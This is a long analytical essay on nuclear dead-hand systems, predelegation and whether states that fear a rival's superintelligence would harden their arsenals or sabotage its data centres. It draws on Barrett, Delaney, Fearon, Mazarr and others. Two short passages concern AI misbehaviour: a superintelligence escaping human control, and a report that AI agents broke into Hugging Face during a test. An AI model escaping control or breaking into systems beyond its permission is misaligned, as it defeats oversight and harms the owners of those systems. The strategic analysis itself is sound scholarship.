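A fault tree starts with an accident and works backwards through the events that could cause it. Some events must happen together, while others are alternatives. In the RAND study *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett drew one for a mistaken launch through Perimeter. Five things must coincide:

- Russia has a working Perimeter system.
- Its leaders believe they are in a crisis or a conventional war with the United States.
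- They activate the system.
- The system receives false signs of a nuclear attack.
- The officer in the bunker lets the launch go ahead.

The false signs are an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow and a loss of command communications at about the same time. A meteor or a terrorist's nuclear bomb could cause the explosion, and a cyberattack or a technical failure could cut communications.

Meteors are the lesser worry. About eight a year explode with the energy of at least a thousand tonnes of TNT. In October 1990 American satellites recorded one over the Pacific as a possible nuclear explosion, and the Pentagon took months to establish what it was. But if such meteors fall evenly over the Earth, one would explode within 50 kilometres of Moscow only about once in 8,000 years, usually at high altitude. To start a war by accident, it would also have to arrive during a crisis while communications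 were down.

A bomb is more dangerous because it can meet both conditions at once. In Barrett's scenario, Russia has activated Perimeter during a crisis with NATO. Terrorists set off a nuclear weapon near Washington, and another explodes near Moscow two minutes later. The Moscow blast triggers the sensors and cuts the bunker's links to headquarters and its ordinary radio and television reception, but some of its links to the missiles survive. The officer on duty has felt the explosion, doesn't know about the one near Washington, and has about an hour to decide whether to launch at the United States.

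Barrett did not put a probability on this part of the tree. An earlier paper, *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), estimated the probability of a different route to war, a launch caused by a false missile warning. It multiplied the probabilities of events that must coincide and added the probabilities of alternative paths to a launch. The median estimate was a 0.9 percent chance per year that the United States or Russia would launch by mistake, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent. The calculation assumed that false alarms occur independently of one another, an assumption that Sagan and Leveson distrust.

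Barrett mainly recommends giving Perimeter better sensors that can tell an American attack from a Chinese one, a terrorist's bomb or a meteor. He also wants a design that outsiders could not deceive or activate. He does not suggest that Russia scrap the system, because some analysts think it is less dangerous than launching on warning. The United States could also help by avoiding anything that looks like preparation for a first strike. Barrett suggests it consider not developing further electromagnetic pulse weapons that seem aimed at Russian command links. If Russian officers know that such weapons exist, they are more likely to mistake an ordinary breakdown for the start of an attack. Forgoing these weapons would reduce that risk without making Russian retaliation any less certain.

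### An officer who can launch without permission

Predelegation, which authorises officers in advance to launch on their own, is cheap and works even if an enemy destroys every link to the capital. But code locks cannot stop an officer from misusing that authority, as Feaver and Geers explain in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*. An officer who may have to act alone must already hold everything needed to give a valid order, and can therefore give an unauthorised order that looks genuine to everyone further down the chain of command.

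Most officers would never abuse this power, but some might interpret it broadly. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who had led the American bomber force, told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviet Union massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Giles David Arceneaux of the University of Colorado argues that leaders make nuclear use more likely when they delegate launch ability early in a crisis. Leaders who fear decapitation would most want to delegate it at that point.

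A government could require two officers at different sites to agree before retaliating. If each had a 90 percent chance of surviving an attack and staying in contact, there would be an 81 percent chance that both were available. If either could act alone, the chance that at least one was available would be 99 percent. Requiring both would lower the chance of being able to retaliate by 18 percentage points, in exchange for protection against one reckless or mistaken officer.

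Officers might also not follow the rule in practice. Feaver describes a "paradox of control", in which subordinates who find the rules too restrictive to do their jobs invent workarounds that their superiors may not know about. For example, two officers who feared losing contact might share their codes.

### Someone else's bomb

In 1960 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* mentioned predictions that minor dictators would soon be able to startle the great powers with a nuclear explosion. Barrett is especially worried about an attack by another state, because a state would probably strike communications and set off explosions at nearly the same time, the combination Perimeter checks for. The attacker might not intend to start a war between Russia and the United States.

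AI gives an impostor more ways to make such an attack convincing. Shanahan warns that an adversary could fabricate audio or video of political and military leaders, or tailor false information to distort the warning signs of an attack. An officer who still had a radio might hear a fabricated recording of an American president announcing a war that had not begun.

A state could require explosions at several distant places before it launched, since a terrorist group is unlikely to have more than one or two bombs. An enemy that knew this could try to kill the country's leaders with a single warhead and stay below the threshold. The state could reduce this risk by setting two thresholds. After a single explosion and a broken link, authority would pass to a surviving political leader, and only a larger attack would let the bunker launch by itself. But that leader would have to be found quickly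 and might be misled.

### A system that stays on

Barrett and colleagues assumed that the most likely rate of US–Russian crises was one every 50 years, with each lasting 13 to 30 days. A dead hand switched on only during such crises would run for roughly one day in a thousand. Leaving it on all the time would give faults about a thousand times as long to cause a launch, although each crisis day is more dangerous than an ordinary one.

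Leaders may still be slow to turn it off. Feaver and Geers write that military commanders should return their authority as soon as the president is back in contact, but that this would be difficult in a fast-moving crisis. A government that feared a rival's AI would face this problem for longer than one in a standoff like the Cuban missile crisis, because its fear that the rival's next model would find its submarines might last for years.

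The safeguard is to make activation expire unless the leaders renew it. A missed message would then turn the dead hand off, unlike in Goldstein and Salib's system, so an enemy could disarm it by jamming the renewals until activation expired. It would also be off during the kind of surprise peacetime attack Pimpale describes.

An option with smaller drawbacks comes from Podvig's proposal for missiles on alert. The state would secretly lower its readiness part of the time, and an attacker that could not tell when would have to assume full readiness. Barrett and colleagues estimated that if both countries did this half the time, the risk of a mistaken launch would fall by about half. A dead hand could do the same and keep much of its deterrent effect. The secret would be harder to keep from a rival whose AI was good at detecting small changes in military routine.

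### Nothing to call back

Once a dead hand has ordered a launch, people have little chance to intervene. Even when a system is designed to let people intervene, they may fail to do so. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of an automated American air defence system that shot down a British aircraft in Iraq in 2003, killing both people aboard. The operators had a minute to override the system but didn't, because they trusted it.

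Missiles on test flights usually carry explosives that controllers can set off by radio if a missile goes off course. The United States could have added such explosives to its operational missiles. General Thomas Power, LeMay's successor at Strategic Air Command, objected that someone with inside knowledge could use them to disable the weapon. According to Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, which quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser, the command feared that the Soviet Union might find a way to blow up every missile in flight.

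Frankel (1990) argued in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* that a country could protect such a system from enemy interference. A separate single-use code for each missile would at least prevent an enemy from destroying the whole force with one stolen code. But the system might be least useful after a false launch by a dead hand. The launch would have happened because the leaders, though alive, had lost contact with their forces, and the same broken link could stop them from sending the order to destroy the missiles.

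A delay before launch would avoid this problem if engineers could restore the link in time. As with the grace period for missed cancellations, the delay would reduce the certainty of retaliation much less for submarines than for silos.

### How does this compare with attacking an AI program?

The risk of an accidental launch builds up over years, whereas a government that bombs a rival's data centres takes much of its risk at once. If the bombing had a 5 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, a dead hand that launched by mistake once in 10,000 years would take about 500 years to reach the same total risk. At 0.9 percent a year, the median that Barrett and colleagues found for false missile warnings, it would take less than six years. That figure covers two whole countries and does not describe a dead hand, but the difference shows how much the comparison depends on the rate of accidental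 launches, which nobody has measured.

A government can use the intervening years to find faults, improve the system or switch it off, but it cannot take back an attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) notes that leaders who have taken an irreversible step on poor information may find it politically damaging to back down. The rival would have a reason to hit back because it had been deliberately wronged.

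However, a government that escalates deliberately can choose how far to go. If its data centres are attacked, it can respond with sanctions, sabotage or a limited strike. A dead hand that fires by mistake may use much of the arsenal immediately. The country under attack would have only minutes to decide whether to believe that the launch was an accident, and few governments would find that explanation convincing.

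The two dangers can also combine. Data centres depend on power grids and communications networks, and the Federation of American Scientists expects damage to one to spread to others. An attack on an AI program might therefore cut a nuclear state's leaders off from their forces. Perimeter would still not launch without a nuclear explosion. The system that Goldstein and Salib imagine has no such requirement, so bombing a data centre could launch the missiles if the outage lasted longer than the interval between cancellations.

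## Would states that fear AI choose guaranteed retaliation over an attack?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. Goldstein and Salib instead expect states to protect their nuclear arsenals when those arsenals are in danger.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the arrangement they describe mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could destroy the other and survive. They reason that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival in either case, because the rival could use it as a weapon if it kept control and would endanger everyone if it lost control. They therefore expect states to disable such a project, by means ranging from covert interference with training runs to physical damage. Because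 every government would expect this, none would race for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM is already the default and want governments to make it more stable.

Goldstein and Salib expect that if approaching AGI seemed able to neutralise nuclear arsenals, governments would harden them, and perhaps also give more people launch authority or build dead hands. They call these measures "extraordinarily dangerous" and think a government would accept the danger only if it considered the threat of domination dire enough.

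They do not discuss attacking the rival's AI program, so the claim that states would protect their arsenals instead of attacking goes further than they do. That claim rests on five assumptions. The state must notice the danger in time, be able to protect its arsenal before the rival's AI is ready, and find protection that works. The drawbacks of attacking data centres must be too great or the benefits too small, and the state must mainly fear losing its deterrent.

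### Would the state notice in time?

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has collected the arguments for and against MAIM. He thinks China would probably see an American superintelligence coming, because China has capable intelligence services, American AI companies probably cannot keep them out, and even a rapid acceleration of AI research would probably take months or years.

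There are also reasons for doubt. Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellite images can show roughly how much computing a data centre can do, but not which programs it runs. Companies may also keep their most advanced models to themselves for longer. A spy who steals an accurate description of a new model still has to work out how the model will affect the military balance.

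This uncertainty is a bigger problem for an attacker than for a state that wants to protect itself. An attacker has to choose a moment, and AI development offers no event as clear as a missile launch. The United States could enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Delaney replies that a vague red line can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would make NATO shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably send more if it knew that NATO would never shoot. A state that wants to hide its launchers needs no red line and can start as soon as it becomes suspicious.

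In Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether faster progress would help. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage fears a faster race because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security.

Leaders' beliefs about AGI may matter more than the facts, so Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential to a nervous rival. But Mueller notes that companies exaggerate it to attract investment. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) writes in the newsletter *Import AI 430* that experts who convince governments that AI will be immensely powerful may also make those governments more willing to attack.

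How strongly a state fears AI should affect which course it chooses. A modest fear is enough to justify netting and decoys, but a government would need to be much surer of the danger before it risked a war.

### Could it protect its arsenal before the rival's AI was ready?

Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s and thinks armed forces would then need more than a few years to adopt it widely. That would give a worried state time to build mobile launchers and perhaps submarines. But Goldstein and Salib wrote in March 2025 that governments might have to deal with the problem within two to five years.

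Fearon argues that even if AI advances quickly and designs a brilliant weapon, people would still have to build factories, settle thousands of details and train forces to use it. The same steps would delay the defender's new silos and submarines, but not changes to its launch procedures. A government with only six months' warning could predelegate launch authority, and might do so because it had no safer option. Short warning therefore makes predelegation, the most dangerous part of Goldstein and Salib's prediction, more likely.

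A state considering an attack also has limited time to act. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could use it to prevent the attack. A government that waited too long might be unable either to attack or to protect itself.

Based on the history of nuclear weapons, Fearon thinks states are more likely to protect their forces than to attack. When one state's ability to strike first improves, the other usually takes countermeasures, though politics and bureaucracy affect how quickly and how well it does so. Nuclear states with similar fears mostly protected their forces, but they generally had years to do it.

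### Would the protection work?

Most specialists who have studied the problem doubt that AI could reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, though Pimpale and Aschenbrenner think it might.

Delaney considers it more than 50 percent likely that the only state with superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could dominate every rival. A reader who had investigated the same question replied that the chance was below 10 percent, because nearly all the military abilities people imagine would fail to eliminate a second strike. Both figures are personal judgements. Delaney's also covers other routes to dominance, such as economic growth that leaves every other country behind, so it is not an estimate of the chance that AI could disarm a nuclear state.

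Even imperfect protection of a nuclear arsenal can discourage a disarming strike. Fearon thinks leaders would seldom attempt one just because their chances of success had improved, since few political goals would justify the risk. Delaney expects that even an ingenious attack, such as one using tiny drones to jam missile launchers, could leave dozens of warheads ready to fire.

The case for attacking is strongest if no protection could work. A government that believed AI could do anything physics allows would have little reason to spend money on missile submarines. Fearon rejects that assumption, but writes that if it held, the only rational policy would be to destroy all research on such AI everywhere at once.

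### What would an attack on data centres achieve?

Delaney lists six kinds of attack that China might make on American AI, from the least severe to the most:

- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres;
- untraceable sabotage, such as paying criminals to cut fibre-optic cables;
- frequent assassinations of leading researchers;
- conventional missile strikes on data centres and power grids;
- tactical nuclear strikes on the same kinds of target;
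- nuclear explosions high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across much of the country.

He thinks China is far less likely to use the methods at the bottom of the list than those at the top. Governments already tolerate a good deal of hacking, whereas a missile strike on American soil could start a world war.

Mazarr doubts that the milder methods would be enough. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The United States could also move its AI development into hardened underground sites or spread training across many places.

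Delaney replies that computing power is still concentrated in a few places and that moving it would take time and money. A saboteur might also corrupt a model without destroying anything. China could insert malicious code into a training run, or just claim to have done so, and the United States might then be afraid to use the model in its armed forces.

High-altitude nuclear explosions would do the most damage, perhaps setting AI development back by years. But they would be a nuclear attack on the United States, and China would need a secure arsenal to deter an all-out response. A state planning the most effective attack would therefore have to protect its nuclear forces anyway.

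A threat to retaliate in kind might not deter a state that was losing the AI race from attacking. If each side wrecked the other's data centres, the side with the weaker AI would lose less. Mueller compares this to a chess player giving up a rook to take a queen. The leading state would have to threaten something worse, and its rival might not believe the threat.

The leading state can also make an attack less rewarding. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy draws on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. It aims to avoid disaster whichever way the race to AGI goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. This is a recommendation, not evidence that governments will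 behave this way. But if the leading state adopted it, sabotage would achieve less, and a lagging nuclear state would have more reason to protect its own forces.

Delaney suggests that a supporter of MAIM might instead favour putting data centres in remote places with less than the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what was happening and sabotage it without killing many people. Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. In his view, guaranteed retaliation kept the peace because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM would make the threat of a first strike permanent.

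### Is losing the deterrent the main fear?

Mueller lists four powers that believers in AGI expect it to provide:

- offensive military and cyber power that other states cannot resist;
- defences that make its owner invulnerable, even to a large nuclear attack;
- explosive economic growth;
- tools for manipulating other countries' political systems.

Guaranteed retaliation could counter much of the first two. It would do little about the others, because a government could hardly threaten nuclear war over a rival's growth rate or propaganda.

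Goldstein and Salib doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. An American government might therefore attack China's AI program to protect its influence there, even if its own nuclear arsenal were invulnerable.

Retaliation also offers no protection against a superintelligence that escapes human control. Such an AI might not care whether any country survives, so threatening to destroy its country of origin would be pointless. Hendrycks and colleagues give loss of control as one of their main reasons for sabotage, and that reason holds even if every nuclear arsenal is safe.

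Fearon gives the best reason to think that the fear of losing the deterrent matters most. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side usually won conflicts between great powers. Conflict between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A much richer country might still lose if it cared less about the outcome. A state with a secure arsenal could therefore fall far behind in AI and still expect to survive. Its leaders might then accept other losses rather than start a war that could kill most of their people.

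### How likely do researchers think an attack is?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, use four variables to assess the danger of preventive war:

- how the balance of power is likely to shift;
- how well different kinds of preventive action would work;
- what they would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including conflict over extreme demands it might make once it is stronger.

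According to a passage that Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. A gradual spread of AI would reduce the danger, because a state that was behind could hope to catch up.

Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely. They think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a retitled version of their study, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks.

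This finding gives a lagging state another reason to protect its arsenal. If the main danger is that the owner of AGI will attack to keep others from catching up, guaranteed retaliation helps deter that attack too. Bombing the leader's data centres would help only if it prevented the monopoly on AGI.

Delaney's estimates look more alarming. He breaks the case for MAIM into three claims and gives a probability for each, assuming that the ones before it are true:

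- China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless: about 70 percent.
- China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months: about 60 percent.
- The United States will then back down and not risk a world war: about 60 percent.

The chance that all three are true is:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 percent

The first two figures alone imply a 42 percent chance that China will attack American AI and delay it substantially. This may be consistent with Burdette and Demelash, because Delaney counts cyberattacks and secret sabotage as well as open war. *Demonstrating Restraint* nevertheless puts Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is, and Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

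Delaney's calculation does not separately account for the chance that China protects its arsenal instead of attacking. Protecting it would mostly lower the first figure, because China would be less likely to expect to become powerless if it were confident it could retaliate. If better protection halved that figure from 70 to 35 percent and left the others unchanged, the chance of a damaging attack would fall from 42 to 21 percent. The three figures may also depend on one another, since, as Delaney points out, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

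### What if the loser of the race cannot retaliate?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* presents an economic model of states racing to deploy AGI, not of attacks. The model assumes that the winner will dominate the loser completely and that the loser has no credible second strike, but it also shows how much depends on that assumption.

Two states must decide whether to deploy an AGI that might cause a global catastrophe. The letters in the model have these meanings:

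- **V** is the value of a safe AGI.
- **S** is the share of that value that the loser keeps.
- **π** is the chance that the AGI is safe.
- **D** is the damage that each state suffers if it is not.
- **I** is the cost of deploying it.

A state prefers to deploy first when its expected payoff from leading is higher than its expected payoff from following:

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I > SπV − (1 − π)D

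The damage term is the same on both sides, because an AI catastrophe would hurt both states whichever one caused it. It therefore cancels out, leaving:

V > I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π]

Suppose I is 10, D is 500, π is 0.8 and the loser keeps nothing. Each state will want to deploy first if V is above 12.5, but deployment produces an expected gain only if V is above 137.5. The range between those values is the model's "suicide region", in which both states race even though the winner should expect a loss. Doubling D to 1,000 raises the upper limit to 262.5 but leaves the lower one at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe does not slow the race.

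In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that waits can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. The study attributes the difference partly to the lack of a second strike in the AI race. But the damage term cancels because both states would suffer the catastrophe, and it would still cancel if both had secure arsenals.

The main effect of guaranteed retaliation would be to raise S, because a winner that could not safely threaten the loser would have to leave it with more. If the loser kept 40 percent of the value, neither state would race until V reached 62.5. If it kept half, neither would have any reason to race. In the example, however, the suicide region disappears only when the loser keeps about 48 percent. An arsenal that protected a country's territory but not its share of the new wealth might leave it with much less than that.

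The two predictions differ mainly in whether they assume that a state that loses the race could still retaliate. If it could, it can protect itself and has less need to attack, but otherwise protection is wasted and it may see sabotage as its last chance. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and concludes that a race would then make great-power conflict more likely. The advantage usually given as the reason to race is therefore also a reason not to. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also counts preventive war among the dangers of a race, but questions whether the winner could dominate the losers completely.

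A state might also choose neither if it trusted its rival to show restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* concedes that promises would probably not be enough if China were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. But China may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it or that it would last. Modest reassurance might then keep China from attacking.

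### What have governments done so far?

Several nuclear states have recently taken steps that resemble Goldstein and Salib's prediction, but for other reasons.

| State | Recent measures | Reasons that officials or analysts give |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Expanded the Perimeter bunker and developed Poseidon and Burevestnik | American missile defence, and the need for a command system that can survive an attack |
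| China | Built silos, warning satellites and more warheads | American surveillance, precise conventional weapons and missile defence |
| United States | Spread warning sensors among more satellites and explored AI for NC3 | Threats to its satellites, and faster human decisions |
| North Korea | Passed a law requiring automatic retaliation | South Korean plans to strike its missiles and leaders |

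No government appears to have publicly named a rival's AI as its reason for any of these measures. Most of the programs, including Poseidon and the work on the Perimeter bunker, began before governments took superintelligence seriously. AI could still be an indirect reason for China, because it makes surveillance more effective.

In early 2026 Mazarr saw little sign that Washington or Beijing expected a sudden, decisive loss. American officials assumed they were ahead and would stay there. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which using AI mattered as much as having the best model. Those views may have changed, since AI has advanced a great deal since then. *Demonstrating Restraint* also cites research showing that Chinese military analysts treat the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private company's laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

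No known attack on a data centre since 2025 was an attempt to save a nuclear deterrent from a rival's AI. Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but Iran was already at war with the United States and Israel and had no nuclear weapons to protect. OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test. A government could have sabotaged a rival's AI without anyone discovering it, so the public record is weaker evidence about covert attacks than about open ones.

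The record gives little support to either prediction. If leaders do not yet believe that AI could disarm them, their current behaviour is weak evidence of how they would act if they came to believe it.

### Large arsenals, small arsenals and none

A state with a large arsenal can lose most of it and still retaliate. If an attack destroyed 98 percent of 1,500 warheads, 30 would remain. The same rate of loss would leave a state with 50 warheads only one. Russia and the United States can therefore protect themselves by adding decoys, better communications and a few more hiding places to their existing forces. They would also risk the most by attacking each other.

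Russia is a difficult case for both predictions. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has little hope of catching up. But Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals and a working Perimeter system, so it has less reason than most countries to fear a disarming strike. Covert sabotage combined with stronger nuclear forces would suit it better than an open attack.

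A state with a small arsenal has more to fear from better surveillance. It might need new weapons as well as better hiding places, but these take longer to build than predelegation or dead hands take to set up, so a small nuclear state may be the most likely to adopt those measures. It would still be in a poor position to attack a stronger rival's data centres, since its few weapons might not survive the response. Fearon notes that Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any other government cares about removing him, which makes even a small arsenal a believable deterrent against invasion. China has more warheads and, unlike North Korea, some hope of keeping up in AI, which gives it less reason to attack.

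A state without nuclear weapons cannot guarantee nuclear retaliation. It could rely on an ally's nuclear deterrent, seek its own bomb, sabotage the AI program or try to negotiate. Seeking a bomb might provoke a preventive attack like those on Iraq, Syria and Iran. Attacking a nuclear-armed AI leader would be even more dangerous, so the state would probably limit itself to hacking and other deniable acts.

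It also matters whether the target has nuclear weapons. American companies have built data centres in countries without nuclear weapons, including the United Arab Emirates. A government that wanted to slow American AI might consider those sites safer to attack than ones in Virginia or Texas, especially if it doubted that the United States would risk nuclear war over a building abroad.
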